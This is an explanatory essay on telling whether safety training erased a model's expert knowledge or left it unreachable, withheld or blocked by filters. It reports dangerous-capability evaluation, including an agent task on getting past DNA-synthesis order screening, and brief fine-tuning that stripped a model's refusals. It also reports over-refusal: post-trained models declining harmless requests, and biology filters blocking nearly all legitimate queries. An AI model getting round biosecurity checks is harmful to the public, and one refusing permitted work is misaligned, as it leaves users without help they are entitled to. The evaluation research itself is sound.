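# Whether safety training makes a language model lose expert knowledge, and how to check

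## How a language model holds expert knowledge and what safety training changes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar, style and many facts, including specialist facts about medicine, law or virology. They then train it further to behave as an assistant. Part of this second stage, called safety training, teaches it to decline dangerous requests or handle them with care.

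A model may do worse in a specialist field after safety training. The training may have damaged its knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in the model, which either can't retrieve it or is withholding it. A separate program may also be blocking the answer. A user who gets a poor reply usually can't tell which of these happened. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a model stores facts.

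### How a model stores and recalls a fact

A language model learns facts through training. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process of correction in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake, so that it does better. In the first stage, pretraining, the mistakes are bad guesses about the next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Phenylketonuria results from a deficiency of the enzyme phenylalanine hydroxylase." To guess the last two words well, the model needs weights that link this inherited disease to that enzyme. The model produced by pretraining is called the base model.

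Language models learn common facts more reliably than rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that recall follows an S-shaped curve, improving with the size of the model and with how much the training data covers the topic. At the bottom of the curve models make references up, and at the top further growth adds little. The fit was decent but not tight, accounting for about 60% of the variation across 16 models, and results for references may not carry over to facts about enzymes. Still, a small model that fails on a rare metabolic disease may never have learned about it, in which case safety training did not cause the failure.

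Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. What changes from one question to the next is the model's hidden states. For every token in the prompt, at every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

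$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. The term $m$ comes from a block known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. A hidden state is thus a running total, and every layer adds something to it.

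Their account of recall has three steps, illustrated here with the phenylketonuria sentence. The input is the sentence up to the word "enzyme". First, MLPs in the early layers add information associated with the disease to the hidden state at the last token of "phenylketonuria", such as phenylalanine, newborn screening, a special diet and the missing enzyme. Next, information about what kind of answer should follow moves from the words "results from a deficiency of the enzyme" to the final token. Finally, in the upper layers, attention at the final token retrieves the matching item from the disease's hidden state, and the model outputs "phenylalanine".

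Geva and colleagues found this by running about 1,200 factual prompts through each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They blocked attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Blocking the path from the subject cut it by up to 60%. Blocking the path from the rest of the sentence cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. Extraction by attention appeared in around 70% of predictions, so the three steps describe what usually happens. The prompts tested general knowledge, such as who owns Beats Music, so applying the three steps to medical knowledge is an extrapolation.

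A model seems to use several layers to retrieve a single fact. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares an MLP layer to a switchboard that connects subjects to facts, and many researchers have tried to find the layer that makes the connection. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They gave two models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and replaced Merkel's hidden states with those of Bill Gates at as many layers as they could while the model still answered "German". This left a set of layers that the model still needed to retrieve the fact, about six on average in one model and eight in the other, often with gaps between them. For roughly 80% of facts, they also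 found a second set, deeper in the network, that did the same job. It remains unclear whether a model ever uses this second set when nobody is interfering with it.

Medical knowledge isn't stored in a separate part of the model either. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, mapped it in five open models using four techniques, including removing a layer and grading how much the answers got worse. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, knowledge of symptoms drew on layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, drugs on 15 to 45, and diseases on 0 to 5 and perhaps 27 to 37. The map is coarse, since a single layer of that model has nearly a billion weights and could contain small specialised clusters.

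A language model has no separate store of medical or legal facts that could be disconnected, unlike a hospital program that looks up drug interactions on a server. A model can be connected to an outside source, most often web search, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates with browsing on and off. Turning browsing off doesn't change the weights. The knowledge at issue here is what the model can still answer from the weights alone, a condition that *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls closed-book. Calling such knowledge "disconnected" can only mean that the weights still encode the fact but the hidden states produced by an ordinary question no longer lead to it. Because one set of weights serves every subject, training a model to refuse questions about poisons can hardly avoid changing weights that also serve pharmacology, and experiments are needed to find out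 whether this does any harm.

### What post-training adds

A base model continues text, so when asked which enzyme is deficient in phenylketonuria, it may well write more exam questions instead of answering. Post-training, which covers all training after the base model, turns it into something people can use.

Safety training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token, as in pretraining but on far less text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead uses answers that the model itself has produced. People compare these answers and mark the better one, developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those choices, and an algorithm then shifts the language model's weights towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly defines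 shortcuts and variants of this method. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a reward model. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, a fixed rule can replace the reward model.

Refusal training uses these same tools on examples where the prompt is a dangerous request and the preferred response declines it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models across training stages and found that base models almost never refused, while their instruction-tuned versions reliably refused harmful requests and also turned down more harmless ones. Refusal seems to be new in the network, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that base and post-trained models store facts in nearly the same places.

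Who writes the refusals used in training can also matter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that training on refusals written by people raised the refusal rate and made the model forget other things, while training on refusals the model had generated itself did neither. The model gave the human refusals a low probability, so fitting them presumably required larger changes to the weights. This is one developer's experience with its own model, but it suggests that any damage from refusal training depends on how the training is done and is not simply a result of learning to refuse.

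Safety training sometimes teaches a model to limit its answer rather than refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to an approach it calls safe-completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as the safety policy permits. If a biology question could serve good or bad ends, the model may give a correct general answer and leave out the operational detail. A reader who doesn't know about the policy could easily mistake this for shallow knowledge.

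### Filters and helpful-only models

A safeguard filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that screens requests or answers and stops the ones it classes as dangerous, without changing the main model's weights. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters sent flagged requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Selected organisations got the same underlying model under another name, Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted. In tests of offensive hacking, with the filters set to block outright, Fable 5 made no progress. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which has the same weights, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

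A model can still refuse requests after developers turn off its filters, because it learned to refuse in training. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only model, an internal version trained to be helpful but not to refuse. SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, uses the word "railfree" for a version with neither filters nor learned refusals. OpenAI disabled its filters for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, but the launch version of the model still refused one task outright. That task tested whether an AI agent could get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, and the railfree version set a new high score on it.

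Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again two configurations of identical weights, describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards and as reflecting the model's underlying capabilities. Yet in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. "No safeguards" evidently refers to the filters, and a tester who took it to mean "helpful-only" would underestimate what the weights can do.

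### How tests measure knowledge

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved examples before it. Du and colleagues, for instance, put two true statements and two false ones before the statement the model had to judge. Such examples show the model the form of the answer but teach it no medicine. They help a base model a good deal, because it hasn't been trained to answer questions and can fail a zero-shot test for that reason alone. If either model in a before-and-after comparison gets a prompt that doesn't suit it, the difference in scores may have little to do with knowledge.

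Scores also depend on question format. If a multiple-choice question lists four enzymes and asks which one is deficient in phenylketonuria, a model that knows nothing about the disease will still pick phenylalanine hydroxylase a quarter of the time by guessing. In a free-recall question, the model has to produce the name itself. SecureBio's World-Class Bio uses open questions on niche biology that only a handful of specialists could answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it.

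In free-recall tests, a model can decline to answer, and its accuracy alone doesn't show how often it does. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly without web access, and the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly. But gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 26% incorrectly, compared with 75% for o4-mini. The newer model left about half the questions unanswered, and its accuracy doesn't show how many of those it could have answered correctly.

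### Why the cause of a poor answer matters

A clinician can get a worse answer than the model could have given if a safety filter sends the question to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and it had expected this to frustrate legitimate users. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic expected the change to help with lab results, symptoms and clinical tasks, but requests it considers dual-use, including ones in virology and toxicology, would still go to the weaker model. A toxicologist who tried Fable 5 that month and judged it mediocre might have been reading the weaker model's answers, while Fable 5 itself could have given better ones. A developer can loosen a filter in weeks but has to train the model again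 to restore erased knowledge.

An evaluator can wrongly take a low score on a dangerous-capability test as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help someone build a weapon. If the knowledge is still in the weights, the score is reassuring only while the model's refusals and filters hold. This is a particular concern with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that their safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the models after release. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol on the DNA-screening task, it would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the model's skill at the task.

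## Erased, unreachable, withheld or blocked

SecureBio could explain the refusal on the DNA-screening task because it also tested a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most testers have only a wrong or missing answer. To identify the cause, they need to define each possible cause by what they would observe, such as a result that would occur if training had erased the fact but not otherwise.

### Four definitions

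Take a model that could name phenylalanine hydroxylase as the missing enzyme in phenylketonuria before safety training, and doesn't name it afterwards.

The fact is *blocked* if a safeguard filter or an access rule outside the model stops the question or the answer. The same weights give the answer once the filter or rule no longer applies.

A *withheld* fact is one that the model stores and can retrieve but has learned not to give. Turning off the filters doesn't make the model give it. Its failures depend on how dangerous a request looks, regardless of how obscure the fact is, and a helpful-only model answers when asked plainly.

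If the fact is *unreachable*, the weights still hold it, but ordinary questions don't bring it out. The model and the helpful-only model both try to answer and get it wrong. A hint, time to reason or a little training then helps more than it would help a model that never learned the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes facts in this state. After training on later facts, a model could no longer answer any test question about certain earlier ones, and most of its wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. Yet the sentences stating the old facts kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from the original training.

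An *erased* fact is no longer stored, and the model would have to learn it again. Hints and brief training help the model no more than they would help one that never learned the fact. Calling a fact erased therefore also requires evidence that the model once learned it, usually from the base model or an earlier version.

Several of these can be true at once. A filter can block a question about a fact that training has already erased, and a model can refuse to answer a question it would have got wrong. Testers therefore have to check for the filter first, then for refusal, and then whether the model still has the knowledge.

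### Availability depends on effort

Any model will produce any fact if the prompt contains it, and "phenylalanine hydroxylase" is only 25 characters long. So getting the answer out proves little unless the same help works less well on a model without the fact. Let $M$ be the model under test and $M_0$ a model that matches it except that it never learned fact $f$. Let $\mathcal{A}_E$ be the prompts and brief training runs that the tester allows and that cost no more than $E$. The fact is available in $M$ at effort level $E$ if

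$$\exists\, a \in \mathcal{A}_E : \quad p(f \mid M, a) > p(f \mid M_0, a)$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer once the tester has applied $a$. An unreachable fact is one that plain questions miss but some larger $E$ brings out. With an erased fact, no $E$ is large enough.

How lost a fact is depends on how much work it takes to recover. A clinician who types one question may not get the fact, even though a laboratory could recover it with a day of further training.

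Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, worked out a related measure for whole tasks. They define the cost of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the model's weights. The program $P$ can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The three pretrained models tested all scored below 30% on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A smaller model, Olmo3-7B, needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best measured score before post-training. After post-training, programs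 longer than 10,000 bits hardly improved its score. Post-training had made the ability reachable with a much shorter program, although part of the reduction may be because post-training included training examples for the same test.

Researchers can find short programs but can't compute the shortest one, so the lengths they report are upper limits on the minimum. Similarly, failing to find a prompt that elicits a fact doesn't show that the model has lost it. Program length leaves out computing time. An instruction to reason at length takes very few bits but may require a lot of computation, so a tester should also report the limits on prompts, samples and training steps.

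Even strong models fail to recall many of the facts they store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model answered each of four questions correctly more often than not, including two asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. Reasoning helped models built for it recall 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed, against 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The experiment had no $M_0$, so a few of the encoded facts may be good guesses, though the researchers chose facts that the passage shouldn't give away. Since recall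 fails this often anyway, we can't blame safety training for an unreachable fact unless an earlier version of the model could reach it.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) found finer gradations of knowledge in a specialist subject. The study asked Llama-3.1-8B for the code numbers of 800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of signs of disease (ataxia, for instance, is HP:0001251). The model's top answer was right for 2.8% of terms, so a single yes-or-no test would have classed nearly all of them as unknown. The study also sampled 50 answers per term from the model, then trained it on all 800 terms. The model needed an average of 11.4 passes through the training data to learn terms with no correct answer among the 50, compared with 2.9 for terms with at least one and about one for terms with five or more.

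### Why faster relearning is a sign of surviving knowledge

Training starts from the model's current weights, so a model that retains part of the link between a disease and its enzyme needs fewer corrections to relearn the fact. If nothing survives, relearning should take as much training as learning the fact for the first time. Psychologists have long used faster relearning to detect memories that people can't recall.

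Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built the missing $M_0$ by teaching invented facts to copies of a small model with 1.5 billion weights. One copy learned the correct answer for each name. A control copy saw the same names and answers but never the pairing, and another copy learned wrong answers. Zhou then trained all the copies on unrelated new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones, and retaught the old facts. The copy first taught the correct answers relearned them faster than the control in all three runs, and prior learning cut the updates needed by about 18%. The copy taught wrong answers had no advantage over the control, which suggests that practice with the question alone doesn't explain the result.

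The saving was modest. The gap between the two copies was widest at around the second update and had nearly closed by the sixteenth, so a tester who trained for longer would have seen both succeed and been unable to tell them apart. Forgetting was also only partial. Attempts to push the copies down to the same level broke the model, so it remains open whether a fact the model can no longer produce at all would still show savings.

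Similar savings appear in other kinds of network. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports that image networks needed less retraining each time they returned to an old task. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech network trained on German and then on another language learned German faster the second time than networks that had never been trained on it. When the researchers swapped layers between networks, swapping the early ones reduced this advantage the most. This is good evidence that the savings came from traces in particular weights and not from a general ability to learn quickly.

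Relearning speed also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that had been trained to forget a set of facts. Text with the same sentence structure as the original material restored them almost fully in about 24 steps, while text that resembled the test questions restored much less. $M$ and $M_0$ therefore need identical retraining, or the comparison can't separate recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge.

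### Hard cases

Suppose the model picks phenylalanine hydroxylase from a list of four enzymes but can't name it unprompted. The fact is unreachable in free recall, provided the model does better than guessing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for guesses by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. With $k$ options and accuracy $a$, the share it truly knows is then

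$$\frac{k\,a - 1}{k - 1}$$

so 40% accuracy with four options means 20% known. Real models don't guess so evenly. One that can rule out two of the enzymes on general grounds will beat chance without knowing this disease, and only a comparison with $M_0$ would expose it.

Models often recognize facts that they fail to recall. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but not when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

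A model can sometimes recover an answer from a much smaller hint than a list of options. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models only the first token of the correct answer. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. But the first token also makes guessing easier, just as someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris. To account for this, they compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely. In four models, the correct opening led to a more confident continuation in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some knowledge beyond what the hint gave them, but less than the raw gains suggest.

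If the model names the enzyme in English but not in German, the fact is stored but unreachable in German. A simple check is to let the model answer in English and translate. This kind of damage can be large without showing up in ordinary scores. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found that after further training on legal text, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model gained 0.4% on a broad knowledge test but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness. But knowledge in different languages isn't entirely separate. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), facts unlearned in one language tended to fade in others too, while side effects on other knowledge mostly stayed within the language of the training. Failures tied to wording within one language seem rarer, at least for encyclopedic facts. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between phrasings and found no significant effect.

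Vague answers are harder to classify. A model that describes phenylketonuria as "a metabolic problem best discussed with a doctor" has neither refused nor answered. Thede and colleagues measure what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it tends to do by default and how reliably it follows instructions. They count hedging and narrow coverage as default behaviour. That classification fits a model that has learned to withhold details it knows. But an answer can also be vague because the model lacks the details, or because a filter has passed the question to a weaker model, so the reply alone isn't enough to identify the cause. With the filters off, a tester could ask for equally obscure details on a harmless topic. If those answers are precise, the model has probably learned to be vague on the sensitive topic.

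None of the four labels fits a model that still knows the facts but no longer combines them. It may state that phenylalanine hydroxylase needs a helper molecule, tetrahydrobiopterin, and that some babies can't make enough of it, but fail to connect these facts when asked why a baby with a normal gene for the enzyme has high phenylalanine. The facts are still available, but the skill of combining them has suffered. A tester can apply the definition of availability to that skill, with a task in place of $f$, and may find it erased or just hard to reach. Either way, an auditor who scores only the combined question will wrongly report that the model has lost the facts.

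The last case is a hospital assistant that looks up drug interactions in a database. If an access rule stops the assistant from querying the database, the fact is blocked, and restoring access brings it back. If the fact was never in the model's weights, training can't have erased it from them. If the connection is open but the model has learned not to query the database, the fact is withheld. A server crash is a fault, and none of the labels applies to it.

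### Is post-training superficial?

Researchers have two opposed expectations about these questions. One is that post-training mostly changes how a model expresses what it already knows. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They trained a 65-billion-weight base model on 1,000 examples, and human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. So few examples can't have contained the knowledge in those answers, so nearly all of it must have come from pretraining.

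Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took answers from post-trained models and checked which token the base model would have written next at each position. On average, the two models' top choices matched 77.7% of the time. The models differed most on openings such as "Thank" and "However", apologies, and safety warnings, while words that carried knowledge mostly matched.

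This method can't detect lost knowledge, though, because it starts from what the post-trained model wrote, and a fact that the model has lost won't appear there. High agreement shows that the post-trained model's facts came from the base model, but not that all of the base model's facts survived.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have mostly argued that post-training adds more than the hypothesis allows. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls it "at best, an over-simplification". The paper found that a model picks up the style of a task from about 100 examples, while its reasoning keeps improving with thousands. A model trained on the LIMA examples solved 14.7% of a set of mathematics problems, against 46.5% for one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. An AI judge still preferred the LIMA-style answers 84.4% of the time,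 evidently because of their style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a little training can unlock most of an ability even when the last few points take far more. This reply fits the paper's numbers, but the dispute is about what post-training adds and leaves open what it might destroy.

Safety may be one of the shallower things a model learns. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes were enough to make base models safe and non-toxic but left a gap on mathematics and truthfulness tests. So in principle, a developer could teach refusal without disturbing stored facts. But nothing in ordinary safety training keeps the changes that shallow, and the datasets are much larger than LIMA, which included only 13 examples of harmful requests. Safety datasets usually contain more than 100,000 examples, according to *Spurious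 Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

The opposite expectation, that any change to shared weights can damage the knowledge stored in them, is much older. Researchers have written since the late 1980s about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) showed that such forgetting is not inevitable, contrary to what it describes as a widespread belief. Slowing down learning on the weights that mattered most for old tasks let a network keep its skill at several Atari games it had learned one after another. Damage is therefore a risk of training without such protection, but not a certainty. Finding facts in the same places after post-training doesn't rule out damage, since Du and colleagues also report that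 post-training adapts the base model's representations of knowledge and develops new ones.

Both expectations can hold in a single training run. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on invented biographies and found both a sudden, reversible loss of access and a slow erosion of individual facts. The erosion should worry a specialist more. The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns nearly all of a model's knowledge, and virology is a tiny part of that. Post-training could leave 99% of what a model knows intact and still wipe out much of what it knew about one family of viruses, while its average score on general questions would hardly change.

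## How fine-tuning can hide facts that are still stored

Fine-tuning a model on new examples can cut off its access to old facts within a few hundred steps, though some of that access can return. Zheng and colleagues named this effect spurious forgetting after observing a chat model that had refused every harmful request in a test. After brief further training, the model refused none of them, but training it on ten examples of refusals brought its score back to about 99%. Ten examples are too few to replace full safety training, so most of what the model had learned must still have been there.

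### A collapse within 150 steps

To study the effect on facts, the researchers designed a test so that they knew exactly what the model had learned. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a new network on short biographies of 100,000 of them. Then, without adding any facts, they trained it to answer questions about people from those biographies, such as "Which university did Curtis Chase Emley study?" Finally, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

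Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of the final stage's 62,500 steps, then slowly rose to about 20%. To find out how much knowledge was left, the researchers took copies of the network at many points in training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the final copy scored 96%. The fall was measured on the first token of each answer and the recovery on the whole answer, which is harder to get right, so the difference in measures doesn't exaggerate the recovery.

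This result is convincing because the researchers tested the copies on questions they had not used for retraining. A high score on the retraining questions could have meant that the network had learned the answers again. The two halves shared no facts, and the researchers had picked nearly every attribute at random, so one person's birth city gave no clue to anyone else's. A network that had lost the facts could only have guessed, with a chance of about 1 in 100 for a degree subject and 1 in 200 for a birth city. Retraining could teach the copies how to answer, but it could not give them the facts they needed to get 96% of the unseen questions right.

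Zheng and colleagues turn this reasoning into a definition. Let $L(M)$ be model $M$'s average error on the old questions. Forgetting is spurious if

$$L(M_{\text{after}}) \gg L(M_{\text{before}}) \quad \text{and} \quad L(M_{\text{retrained}}) = L(M_{\text{before}})$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the new training, and the retraining examples share no facts with the old test questions or the new training. Taken literally, the second condition demands a full recovery. A score of 96% falls slightly short, so the network may have lost a few facts for good by the end. Real medical knowledge is also harder to split cleanly. Retraining on half of the inherited metabolic diseases would teach a model something about the other half, because related diseases often involve related enzymes.

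On this account, the network lost "task alignment", the ability to apply stored facts to a particular task. The weight changes fit that description. The first 150 steps of the final stage moved the weights within almost the same space as the earlier question-and-answer training, as if undoing it. Later steps moved them in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers. But the new questions had the same format as the old ones, so it isn't obvious why learning to answer them should disrupt the old answers.

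### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues propose a detailed mechanism. They also used invented biographies, but they controlled which answers the old and new facts shared. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the other. The researchers trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) until it had learned both groups perfectly, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

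Recall of group A collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as the network learned the new people, and then declined slowly. The recovery happened although nobody from group A appeared in the training again. Recall of group B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing. A second transformer, which included MLP blocks like those in ordinary language models, went through the same phases less severely. Its recall of group A fell to 53%, returned to 93% and then declined to 75%.

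When recall was lowest, the first transformer recalled only 12% of group A's facts. For 86% of the group's facts, though, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in group A's half. The network could still distinguish group A's facts from one another, but it now ranked answers from the other half above the correct ones.

### How a shared shift hides old answers

The researchers reproduced this behaviour in a much simpler network, an associative memory, which links each key (the subject of a question) to a value (the answer). They built the keys from two parts:

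$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the vector $\mu$, and each fact $i$ has its own random direction $e_i$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. For questions about missing enzymes, $\mu$ would represent what those questions share, and $e_i$ would represent what is specific to phenylketonuria.

The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. It rescales the hidden state to a fixed length (normalization), then multiplies it by a second matrix to score every possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

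Now suppose the network learns $n$ new facts. Each new fact $b$ produces an error signal $\delta_b$, and training changes $W_1$ to reduce that error for key $k_b$. The hidden state of an old fact $a$ passes through the same matrix, so it moves too:

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The dot means rate of change, and $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal. The product $k_b^\top k_a$ measures how much two keys overlap. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the particular parts contribute little and the overlap is close to $\alpha$ for every pair. The approximate result contains nothing specific to fact $a$, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed.

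How far they move depends on the new answers. At the start of fine-tuning, the network spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers. If every correct answer lies in one half, every error signal includes a correction towards that half, and these corrections add up. The corrections towards particular answers differ from person to person, so they mostly cancel out in the average. When the new answers come from both halves, the corrections towards each half largely cancel out too.

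The shared correction also works much faster than the individual ones. In the main simulation, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts. The shared correction entered each hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while a new fact's own correction entered with a weight of 1/128, 64 times smaller. The network therefore learned which half contained the new answers long before it learned the answers themselves.

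In this invented example, a medical model has stored which enzyme is missing in phenylketonuria. A developer then fine-tunes it on new facts about viruses, and the answers are all viral enzymes. Suppose this raises the model's score for every viral enzyme by 5 points, whatever the question.

| Possible answer | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
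| Phenylalanine hydroxylase (correct) | 6 | 6 | 83% | 23% |
| Tyrosinase | 4 | 4 | 11% | 3% |
| Lactase | 3 | 3 | 4% | 1% |
| Neuraminidase (viral) | 2 | 7 | 2% | 64% |
| Integrase (viral) | 0 | 5 | 0.2% | 9% |

The top answer is now neuraminidase, which makes no sense for an inherited disease. But the correct enzyme, phenylalanine hydroxylase, is still about seven times as probable as tyrosinase and still ranks above lactase. Subtracting the 5 points restores every probability exactly. If fine-tuning had instead lowered only phenylalanine hydroxylase's score, from 6 to 3, tyrosinase would have overtaken it, and no correction applied equally to all questions could fix that. This second kind of change causes the slow erosion.

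In the associative memory, recall of group A fell to 17%, but the correct answer still ranked first within its half for 93% of the facts. When the researchers removed only the part of the weight change that acted on $\mu$, recall rose to 100%.

Similarly, in the transformers they subtracted the average score change across old facts about the same attribute from each old fact's scores. The collapse disappeared in both. In the transformer with MLP blocks, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse than the real one. Apparently the shared shift brings many old facts close to losing first place, and small changes specific to each fact then make them lose it.

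This mechanism may not explain the collapse that Zheng and colleagues saw. They drew the new people's cities, universities and employers from the same lists as the old people's, and in Palit and colleagues' experiments that arrangement led only to a slow decline. Palit and colleagues suggest that a shift towards new answers may be one form of lost task alignment, so there may be others.

### Why some of the old facts come back

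Normalization makes the collapse worse at first. It fixes the length of the hidden state, so the part that identifies each fact shrinks as the shared part grows. At the lowest point of the collapse in the associative memory, the fact-specific parts had shrunk by about a third. The old hidden states had also become much more alike, with their average cosine similarity rising from 0.06 to 0.54 (0 means perpendicular directions and 1 means identical ones).

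The same constraint later reverses the shift. Let $s$ be the size of the shared shift and $\sigma$ the size of the fact-specific part of the new facts' hidden states. Palit and colleagues derive

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The term $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the fact-specific parts. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the brackets decide whether the shift grows or shrinks.

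Early in fine-tuning, the shared direction helps by moving predictions into the right half, so $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive. It soon drops to nearly zero because the shared direction doesn't distinguish between answers within a half. The network still assigns high probability to wrong answers about individual new people, which makes $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ negative. Subtracting this negative number makes the shift grow, and the larger shift reduces the effect of the wrong guesses.

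Once the network has learned the individual answers, $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ turns positive. The shift then obscures correct information, so further training shrinks the shift. Old and new facts share this shift, so the old answers return as well. Without normalization, the equation reduces to $\dot s = \alpha\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term that shrinks the shift. In simulations without normalization, the old facts never recovered.

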